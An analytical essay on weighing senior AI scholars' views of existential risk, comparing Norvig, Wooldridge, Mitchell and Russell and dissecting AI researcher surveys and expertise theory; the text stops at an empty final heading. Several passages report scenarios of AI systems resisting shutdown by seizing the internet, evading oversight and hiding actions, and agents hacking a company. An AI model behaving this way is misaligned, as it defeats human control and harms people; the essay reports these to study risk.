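# How much weight to give senior AI scholars' opinions on AI risk

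## Who the senior generalists are and why their standing is disputed

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI may become. Some fear an existential risk, which means human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Others talk mainly about present harms, which AI already causes or could cause now, such as misinformation, fraud, bias and intrusive monitoring at work. A person can worry about both, though speakers often treat them as competing for public attention.

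Senior generalists, who are prominent in this disagreement, are established AI scholars known for a broad textbook or survey of the field rather than for building the most capable current systems. Peter Norvig, Michael Wooldridge, Melanie Mitchell and Stuart Russell are well-known examples. Their standing to judge the risk is disputed mainly because AI methods changed so much during their careers.

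For decades the dominant approach was classical AI, which works with explicit symbols, logic, search and planning. A programmer writes down the facts and rules of a problem, and the program searches through possible steps until it finds a sequence that reaches the goal. In a route planner, for example, the roads and distances are stored as data, and anyone who doubts the answer can retrace the procedure that led to it. In deep learning, an engineer instead sets up a neural network, a many-layered web of simple calculations with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, and feeds it large amounts of data. A training procedure then adjusts the settings slightly, over and over, to reduce the network's errors. No one writes the rules that the network ends up following, and they can't simply be read off after training.

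The deep learning product most people have encountered is the language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Wooldridge contrasted language models with older methods in a Royal Society lecture in February 2026. According to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), he said that language models match patterns over vast datasets, whereas "algorithmic intelligence" computes precise, reliable answers to well-defined problems.

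A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and today's frontier models all come from deep learning. The objection to the senior generalists is that they learned one kind of AI work and now judge the products of another. How far this objection holds depends on what work each of them did.

### Four careers and four views

Norvig and Russell published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and according to NDTV, over 1,500 universities in 135 countries now use it. Norvig had started graduate work in AI in 1980, on natural language processing. In Info-Tech Research Group's *AGI Is Here*, a podcast interview from around the book's thirtieth anniversary, he recalled how he and his contemporaries divided the problem. They thought they understood the words on the page, which linguistics described through syntax and definitions. The hard part seemed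 to be what happens in a reader's head, and they expected to need to learn a lot about thinking before a machine could do it. Then engineers gave a network very broad starting assumptions and trained it on billions of words, and this worked.

Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said that he had not anticipated this, and that textbooks "seem obsolete now" because they come out every several years while AI moves on every several weeks. But by his account, nobody really expected the method to succeed. If he is right, his surprise is a poor reason to prefer someone else's judgement to his.

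His career took him far from his graduate topic. He headed the Computational Sciences Division at NASA's Ames Research Center, then moved to Google, where he led the core search algorithms group and served as director of research. He is still a researcher at Google and is also a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. In 2009 he and his Google colleagues Alon Halevy and Fernando Pereira published "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", an essay in which they argued for simple statistical models and very large collections of text over elaborate hand-built theories.

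Norvig told the podcast's host that he worries about misinformation, but less than one might expect, because cheap human labour already produces plenty of it and the bottleneck is spreading it. He also worries about income inequality and about powerful tools in the hands of bad actors. Chatbots are supposed to refuse a request for a pathogen that would kill a billion people, but openly released models let users get around the refusal, and a future system might work out an answer that no document contains. He does not believe in a "hard takeoff", in which one team's system improves so fast that the rest of the world falls behind for good. He thinks bad things will happen but the good will outweigh them. He did not explicitly rank any of this against extinction, so describing him as someone who puts present harms first is an interpretation of his emphasis. The pathogen example, with its billion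 deaths, does not fit that interpretation well.

Wooldridge is Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence at Oxford. The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026) names him as one of the founders of multi-agent systems, the subfield that studies programs with their own goals that must cooperate, compete or bargain with one another. His doctoral thesis used logic to model such systems, and his textbook, *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems*, covers the subfield rather than the whole of AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Michael Wooldridge* lists his tools as formal logic, game theory and social choice theory (the mathematics of group decisions). He still writes about game theory, and Thinking Digital's *Michael Wooldridge* dates his book for general readers, *Life Lessons from Game Theory*, to May 2026.

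Michael Wooldridge has dismissed the idea of a machine takeover for years. In December 2023 he told Evans (2023), in *With the rise of LLMs, what should we really be concerned about?*, that nobody had ever given him a plausible scenario in which AI becomes an existential risk. The dangers he named instead were bad medical advice, which he expected to kill people, and election misinformation. In March 2025 he told the interviewer Johnathan Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Michael Wooldridge*, that it was "deeply implausible" that machines as intelligent as people could make themselves smarter until the process escapes control. He complained that this idea crowds the real risks out of serious debate.

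He nonetheless predicts a major accident because companies are rushing products to market, according to *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026), a summary of his more recent position by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ. His examples are a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems. Either could kill a great many people and end public trust in the technology, but would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

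Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, counts as a generalist because of *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), a survey for general readers. Her doctoral work at the University of Michigan produced Copycat, a program that makes analogies between strings of letters, such as working out what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". She later wrote a textbook on genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions through selection and random variation, and has since tested how well current models form and apply abstract concepts. At a Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. That was more than three years ago in a fast-moving field, and she may not make the same case now.

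Russell, who co-wrote *A Modern Approach*, received his doctorate from Stanford in 1986 with a thesis on reasoning by analogy and induction. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. His later research has largely been about whether AI systems will pursue the goals their developers intend, so he is an alignment specialist as well as a senior generalist.

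His warnings are the gravest of the four. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his view that the race between technology companies could risk human extinction. In September he told NDTV that an existential threat could arise within years if people make mistakes in developing and governing the technology. He thinks slowing down would not be enough. He wants a barrier that a system may cross only after its makers show that it has the necessary safety properties, as manufacturers must for aeroplanes and medicines.

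At the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit, Mint reported, he said artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches or outdoes people in every area) was one to four years away. He also described how a loss of control might begin. In his scenario, AI systems do serious damage, say by shutting down American air traffic control for several weeks, and the government tries to take them offline. The systems respond by taking over the internet, so that switching them off would also shut down the supply chains that millions of lives depend on.

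Russell and Norvig wrote the standard AI textbook together, but they clearly differ in emphasis on AI risk. A listener can't use authorship alone to choose between their views, because it is a reason to trust both of them.

### How well "classical" fits

Of these researchers, Wooldridge best fits the label "classical". Logic was central to the older tradition, and much of his work consists of exact reasoning about well-defined problems. But he is also interested in language models as a researcher. He described to Evans the idea of having one model draft a text and another criticise it until their outputs agree on the facts. This would be a multi-agent system built from deep learning models. "Generalist" arguably fits him less well, because his textbook covers one subfield and his claim to breadth comes from his popular books and lectures.

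The label fits Norvig as a graduate student in 1980 but little of his work since. Web search at Google's scale relied on data long before the present boom. But leading search or a research division is a different job from training a frontier model, so his years at Google do not by themselves answer the objection. Mitchell's analogy programs and genetic algorithms belong to neither the logical tradition nor deep learning. Russell's early work falls within the older period, but his reputation on AI risk comes at least as much from alignment research, which a critic would have to assess separately.

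Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from Wooldridge. He told Evans that language models had affected all ten research groups in his university department, and that some were winding up lines of work that had lost their relevance. Expertise in AI can therefore become outdated quickly. The reply is that long experience teaches things a newcomer cannot know. Bi attributes Wooldridge's scepticism partly to his having lived through earlier rounds of excitement and disappointment. That experience gives him real knowledge of how people have talked about AI in the past, but it helps only as long as the present boom resembles the old ones. The success that surprised Norvig is a reason to doubt that it does.

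### Goldman's question

Most people who hear these scholars disagree cannot check the technical claims, and even some very able outsiders cannot check them fully. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal (among the highest honours in mathematics) in 2026, had founded the institute because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers says he has no expertise in the subject, and he was less worried than Tsimerman. He agreed because he did not know how worried he should be and knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him.

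*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), gave this predicament its standard form. A novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other, and he has either no opinion on the subject or too little confidence in his opinion to judge them by it. Goldman asks whether he can be justified in believing one over the other while he remains a novice. He thinks this is sometimes possible, and that what the novice learns about the speakers can determine whether he is justified. He imagines someone in a parked car, eyes closed, listening to a stranger describe the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is wearing a blindfold. The complaint against senior generalists amounts to saying that, on deep learning, they are as poorly placed to know as the stranger is.

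Goldman's definition of an expert helps make the charge precise. An expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a domain, more than the great majority of people have, and the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this standard. Goldman also separates a field's primary questions, the ones its researchers most want to answer, from secondary questions about what the existing evidence is and what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who can answer only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. Writing a good textbook is strong evidence of secondary knowledge, but weaker evidence that a person can answer a new primary question, such as whether AI could end in catastrophe.

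Goldman offers the novice five kinds of evidence, without claiming that the list is complete.

A novice can first examine the arguments the experts offer. Many of their premises will be what Alvin Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice can still notice whether one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to its own, which is a fallible sign of greater knowledge. Quickness and polish are worse signs, since a good debater can have them without the knowledge. Wooldridge said in 2023 that he had never heard a plausible AI risk scenario, and Russell has since described several in public. The novice cannot judge unaided whether these are plausible, but can look for Wooldridge's reply to them. That first requires establishing what each speaker claims, over what period and with what probability.

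A second source is the agreement of other experts, but their number adds little when their opinions are not independent. Goldman's examples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that one listener hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Anyone comparing the senior generalists with the people who build frontier models, or with alignment specialists, therefore has to consider how independently the members of each group reached their views.

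Third parties also appraise experts, and Goldman counts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as such appraisals. It helps to ask what the appraisers were judging. The Royal Society awarded Wooldridge the Michael Faraday Prize, which honours skill in communicating science in lay terms. The prize is good evidence that he explains AI well, but it was not meant to assess his forecasts. The same care applies to a famous textbook, and it means matching each part of the risk question with the relevant competence.

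The fourth kind of evidence is experts' interests and biases. Some critics suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their own value. Russell told NDTV that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, warned of extinction before the company existed, and that Alan Turing said in 1951 that he expected machines to take control, when there were no technology companies to invest in. This reply addresses only financial motives. Reputation and prior commitment can also bias experts, whether or not they are worried about AI. The sample of opinions that the audience hears can also be biased, if some kinds of expert get a hearing more easily than others.

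The last is track record, which is valuable because a novice can often check it. A novice may not be able to assess an astronomer's eclipse prediction when it is made, but can look up on the day and see whether it was right. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so novices have to check nearer predictions about what AI systems would be able to do and when.

Not every philosopher accepts this way of setting up the problem. According to *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a person faced with conflicting testimony can try to assess the issue himself or assess how reliable the speakers are, and Goldman and his successors chose the second because the first is so unpromising for someone without the training. In practice people do both, as Gowers did when he decided to think the matter through while knowing that he was no expert. A listener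 without his gifts will find the speakers easier to assess than the issue. Assessing them gives the listener a weight for each opinion, meaning how far it should move his own estimate.

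## Establishing what an opinion on AI risk claims

Remarks about AI risk tend to lose detail as people repeat them, and a listener needs that detail to decide how much weight to give them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. The body of the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported this correctly. But the summary at the top attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gave the period as "this decade", which shortened it from ten years to about four.

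Hubinger's own wording is unusually complete. He names an outcome, the death of every human, which is narrower than existential risk because it excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive. He gives a date and attaches no condition, so his figure has to cover whatever he thinks may happen by then, including new laws and progress in safety research. He also states a probability rather than ranking his worries or recommending a policy. Financial Express reports in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that this was his personal view, not an official estimate by Anthropic.

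Other warnings are conditional. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, won't give a percentage. He claims that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. A reader could be 90% sure of that and still think extinction unlikely, because governments may stop the laboratories first. If the chance that anyone builds such a system is 20%, the chance of extinction by this route is 18% (0.9 × 0.2), and quoting the reader's 90% instead would overstate that risk fivefold.

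Sceptical remarks can be just as narrow. When Wooldridge called runaway self-improvement "deeply implausible", he was rejecting one route to catastrophe. His remark that nobody had given him a plausible scenario is broader, but he attached no probability or timeframe to it.

How firmly a speaker endorses a figure also matters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and deep learning pioneer, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. NDTV, in *Will AI End Humanity?*, shortened this to a claim that the chance is 10%. Hinton had agreed only that 10% was reasonable, and he might well have said the same of 5% or 20%.

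### Probability, ranking and priority

Journalists often quote senior generalists on what worries them most. That is a ranking, and it is hard to infer a probability from a ranking.

Suppose that Anna, an AI scholar, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5%, and her colleague Ben puts it at 0.1%. Anna ranks present harms first. She argues that fraud and bad medical advice are already hurting people and that known measures reduce them, whereas nobody knows how to make a superhuman system safe. Ben ranks extinction first. He reasons that a 0.1% chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts, on average, to 8 million deaths. A journalist who went by the rankings would present Ben as the one who fears extinction, although Anna thinks it fifty times as likely.

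By the same arithmetic Anna should expect 400 million deaths, so she can't be ranking by expected deaths alone. She is also thinking about tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given effort would remove. Suppose a budget would reliably prevent 1,000 deaths from bad medical advice. To prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive, the same money would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 8 million. If Anna believes safety research is still guesswork about machines nobody has built, she may doubt that it would achieve even this. Ben may think the budget would remove a thousandth of the risk. A thousandth of 0.1% is one in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths, eight times as many as the medical programme would prevent.

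Anna's position is harder to defend than it looks, because she would need good reasons to be confident that the money couldn't buy even a one in 8 million improvement. But she can object to the method. Nobody could check whether a budget had changed the probability by that much, and a rule that lets enormous stakes outweigh any certain benefit could justify almost any speculative project. Ben can reply that his calculation is too cautious, since it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

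Someone who hears only that Anna puts present harms first doesn't learn her 5% figure or her reasons. Norvig's list of worries has no numbers, so it leaves a listener in much the same position.

### Three per cent and ten per cent

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other because their questions were different. In one, about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their biggest worry, while in the other, the median respondent put the probability of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10%.

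The 3% comes from a University College London team that asked over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team tried automated methods and then sorted the answers by hand. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, which Karanam presents as a corrective to media hype.

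However, every figure in this survey is low. The most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The ranking also depends on how the team grouped the answers. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the four categories come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The true share may be lower, because the percentages for all categories add up to well over 100, so some answers must count more than once. Grouping related categories also raises the share for misuse, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned some form of malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Present harms and human misuse probably do lead the ranking, but by less than the 3% for existential risk suggests.

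Karanam gives no response rate, so a reader can't tell how selective the sample was. Karanam also says that the answers are useful for showing what researchers currently worry about, not for predicting anything. That sensible limit rules out using the 3% as evidence that extinction is unlikely.

The 10% comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question was how likely it is that future AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and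 severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the previous round. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

A researcher can put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% in the AI Impacts survey and still tell the London team that misinformation worries him most. AI Impacts' own data show both attitudes. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% and 43% thought so of two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. Yet 51% of respondents in the same survey put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

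A small October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews suggests the same. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Even so, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

### How solid the AI Impacts figures are

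The median answer to AI Impacts' main question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share giving at least 10% rose from 47% of those who answered the question in 2023 to 51% across its three variants in 2024. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small rise in that share past 50% can move the median from 5% to 10%. The answers also have not risen steadily. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

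*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method. Published in October 2025, it is the journal version of the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. In 2023 the researchers had 2,778 respondents, 15% of those they contacted. They asked about extreme outcomes in several ways, partly to see how much the wording mattered.

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Condition or time limit | Share giving at least 10% |
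|---|---|---|
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence will be extremely bad, for example human extinction | Such machines will exist at some point | 38% |
| AI advances will cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI will cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 51% |
| AI advances will cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 41% |

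"High-level machine intelligence" here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In an online discussion, *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commenter suggested that the 100-year limit explains some of the variation, which makes sense because a deadline can only lower the probability. More people gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from losing control of AI than to extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. That gap is small enough to be chance, because different people answered the two questions. The 38% is harder to explain. Assuming that such machines will exist should, if anything, raise the risk, but the version of the question that assumed this got the fewest high answers. It asked respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely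 good to extremely bad, and seeing the good ones listed may have lowered what they gave to the worst.

Questions about dates showed a much larger effect. In 2024 the researchers forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but they did not put the chance of full automation of all occupations at 50% until 2098, although the two sound almost identical. Grace and colleagues, who found a similar gap in 2023, accept that effects like this are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers, and they point out that AI researchers are not trained forecasters. They still see some value in the answers because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, and nobody has an established method that does better.

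A more common complaint is that the response rate was low, which would make the figures too high if worried researchers were keener to take part. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience who had chosen to attend an event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% on a slightly altered version of the main question. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent self-selection by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in the invitation. Afterwards they found that most groups had responded at similar rates, and that only 10.3% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. These findings are good evidence that the survey wasn't filled in by campaigners, but they can't exclude a milder bias, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond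 think.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a different possibility, that such surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contained too few people from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journals AI Impacts draws on.

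Some of the criticism of the surveys applies to the news coverage of them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that when the 2023 results came out, headlines reported in various wordings that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those headlines left out disempowerment and presented the median of widely scattered answers as a shared belief. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defended her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She argued that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the surveys are, and conceded that her group's terse account of the 2022 round may have contributed to them.

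In a 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, while seniority made little difference. This may be because the arguments for concern hold up when people examine them, or because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate the two explanations.

The result does weaken the objection that estimates are high because people handle small probabilities badly. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of unlikely events and their odds. If inexperience with small probabilities were inflating the AI researchers' answers, those with more practice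 in thinking about such risks should have given lower estimates, but they gave higher ones.

The surveys also asked for advice, and knowing that someone puts the risk at 10% is a poor guide to the policy he favours. Grace and colleagues presented Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. In general, though, they did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Like Anna, they granted that a problem is important without putting it first. At the same time, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which includes much more than Russell's problem. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace of development would make researchers most optimistic,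 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophe" is a looser word than "extinction", and speakers rarely say how bad an event would have to be to count as one. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, had to set a threshold so that 272 experts could compare 24 AI risks. This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published it in June 2026. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

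Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did damage on a similar scale to something intangible, such as democratic norms. The average estimate of the probability of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false or misleading information. False information seems much more likely to cost $100 billion or badly damage a democracy by 2030 than to kill a million people.

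Saeri and colleagues contrast a threshold of a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, with the 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, used in forecasting tournaments. Participants in those tournaments put the probability by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. So an expert who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and one who gives well under 1% may not disagree, if they define catastrophe differently. The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the Delphi panel and the tournaments, because different people answered. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues concede that such people may be more worried than other experts.

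The threshold was also partly a matter of choice. The team first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage every year. Under the original limit, that existing damage would have counted as catastrophic.

Conditions affected the estimates nearly as much as definitions did. In a second scenario, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume that companies and governments took practical, cost-effective measures against the risks. The probability then fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from 17% to 9% for misaligned AI. Quoting only the higher figures leaves out the experts' view that such measures would nearly halve the probability in these two cases. Even then, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic.

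NDTV's article missed these distinctions when it compared Hinton's 10% chance that all humans die with a 10% from the Delphi study, which it offered as evidence that some estimates are less alarming. The two events differ in scale by a factor of thousands, and the Delphi panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to each of 18 separate risks. By the panel's estimates, the chance of at least one catastrophe is at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate how much higher it might be, and they warn against adding up the percentages because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

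They also asked the experts which three risks concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but twentieth for severity, so even specialists who had just estimated harm did not base their concern on severity alone. The study did not cover how easy each risk would be to reduce, which a government deciding where to spend money first would also need to know.

### Today's chatbots and later systems

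Many of the people most worried about AI would agree with sceptics, who often say that today's chatbots pose no threat to humanity. Financial Express reported that Hubinger, after his warning, said the risk from currently available models was low. This is consistent with his estimate of more than 10%, because the systems he fears do not exist yet.

A sceptic who argues from harmless chatbots to a safe future must also assume that the systems people build before the date in question will share the limits of present ones. That is a forecast about technology, and a chatbot's silly mistakes don't establish it. There may be a serious argument for it. A scholar might hold, for example, that deep learning cannot produce a system that plans reliably over months, and a listener can then ask for the evidence. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey round gave machines an even chance of outdoing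 people at every task by 2042. Someone who accepts that date, or anything close to it, can't settle a question about 2050 by looking at a chatbot from 2026.

"Today" also refers to different systems depending on when someone repeats the remark. In 2023 it mostly meant programs that answered questions in a chat window. By 2026, according to the L.A. Times, companies were using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to do market research and negotiate contracts. That summer some 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Anyone who quotes an old reassurance should therefore give its date. Alarming news needs similar care, because a break-in is far less serious than extinction, and arguing from one to the other also requires a premise about what later systems will be able to do.

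## Matching each part of the risk question to the right competence

The most discussed forecast of AI catastrophe depends on four premises: AI systems become capable enough to take control from people, training gives them harmful aims, safeguards fail to stop them, and the damage proves irreversible. Hardly anyone is an expert on all four, so a listener may have good reason to trust a scholar on one premise and no reason to favor that scholar's view on another.

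### Four estimates multiplied together

The probabilities below are invented and only illustrate how the parts combine. Each one assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| Part of the question | Invented probability | Competence that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become capable enough to take control | 0.8 | Building and testing frontier models |
| Training gives such systems harmful aims | 0.3 | Alignment research, theory of agents |
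| Safeguards fail to stop them | 0.3 | Computer security, company management, regulation |
| The damage is irreversible | 0.2 | Biology, nuclear weapons, climate, infrastructure |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1.4% (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0144). If a scholar thinks deep learning will stall and halves the chance that systems become capable enough, the total also halves, to 0.7%. If she instead thinks that training rarely produces harmful aims and cuts that chance from 0.3 to 0.03, the total falls tenfold, to 0.14%. Decades in AI research may give her good grounds for the halving, but she would need to know a lot about how training shapes what a system pursues to justify the tenfold cut. A listener who hears only her total can't tell whether it rests on her strongest subject or her weakest.

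Some of these estimates are already high, so raising them further adds little to the total. Becoming certain that capable systems are coming raises the total only to 1.8%, while becoming certain that the damage would be irreversible raises it to 7.2%. A frontier practitioner's inside view of progress can therefore add little to the estimate of a listener who already expects capable systems, unless it also changes the listener's mind about the other parts.

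It often should, because the parts depend on one another. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing a loss of control. To cause one, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these skills are ways of beating safeguards, so the 0.3 for safeguards has to describe how they would hold against a system that has such skills. A security specialist can't take that figure directly from her tests of current models.

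Some sceptics find the length of the chain reassuring. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objected that doomsday scenarios need a long sequence of conditions and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI is already harmful and that the danger grows as machines become more sophisticated. This doesn't answer Shermer, who can accept that AI does harm and still doubt that it will end in extinction. A better reply is that long chains are easy to abuse. If someone divides the story into ten steps and gives each a 70% chance, the combined probability is less than 3%, even though each step is likely. The multiplication is correct only if each 70% assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which people easily forget.

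There is also more than one chain. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks the strongest argument against the sceptics is that someone could build a dangerous system on purpose. People who study terrorism and crime are better placed than alignment specialists to judge whether anyone with the means would want to. If the chance that someone would is 10%, this route adds at most 0.48 percentage points to the total (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2).

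The product of four guesses is no more reliable than the guesses themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* warns that such figures aren't based on any validated model or method, and that a number can make a guess look like a measurement. Dividing the question into parts can still show two people where they disagree, even if neither can defend a number.

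### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

A scholar may know deep learning well enough to discuss it with experts, or well enough to contribute to it. The sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. According to *American Scientist*, he learned to discuss their subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not do the experiments or the mathematics. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) call this interactional expertise and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to add to the science itself.

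Neither kind of expertise requires a degree. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans draw on a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on those hills and had long kept sheep near a nuclear plant. In some respects their contributory expertise exceeded that of the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can pool their knowledge as long as one of them, or a go-between, can follow the other's subject.

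A senior generalist could be a good go-between for specialists. Judging AI risk takes knowledge from people who train models, people who defend computer networks and people who study epidemics, and many of them can't follow one another's work. Someone who has surveyed the whole of AI for students has practice in learning a specialist field from outside and explaining it accurately, at least within AI. But a go-between combines what specialists have found, so the role gives no special insight into questions they have no findings on, such as how systems that don't exist yet will behave.

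The four well-known generalists differ in their expertise. Wooldridge has contributory expertise in multi-agent systems and probably interactional expertise in training language models. Mitchell contributes to testing current models, which bears on whether AI systems will become capable enough to be dangerous. Russell contributes to alignment research, which bears on whether they will have harmful aims.

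Norvig's years as a research director fit another of Collins and Evans's categories, referred expertise. They noticed that the managers of large scientific projects usually can't do all the science they coordinate, yet understand it better than a visiting sociologist does. They suggest this is because these managers have done original work in a related science and know what making a contribution involves. Referred expertise should help Norvig judge whether a frontier team's account of its own work makes sense, but it won't let him predict what the team's next model will do.

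Collins and Evans say that scientists who speak outside their specialism have nothing special to offer on technical decisions and should count as ordinary citizens. They also note, as other sociologists had before them, that people at some distance from a scientific dispute are surer of the answer than those in the middle of it. Researchers directly involved keep hearing counter-arguments, while everyone else relies on simplified summaries. Textbook writers simplify further by presenting the result without the years of experiment and argument that led to it.

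That habit is harmless when a question is settled, but how advanced AI will behave is still unsettled. A listener should therefore be wary of a scholar who is much more certain of either safety or doom than the people who work on the point in question. The same applies to people who build AI. A machine learning engineer who has only read summaries about engineered pathogens may be more certain than a virologist that they could kill everyone.

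### What the standard textbook covers

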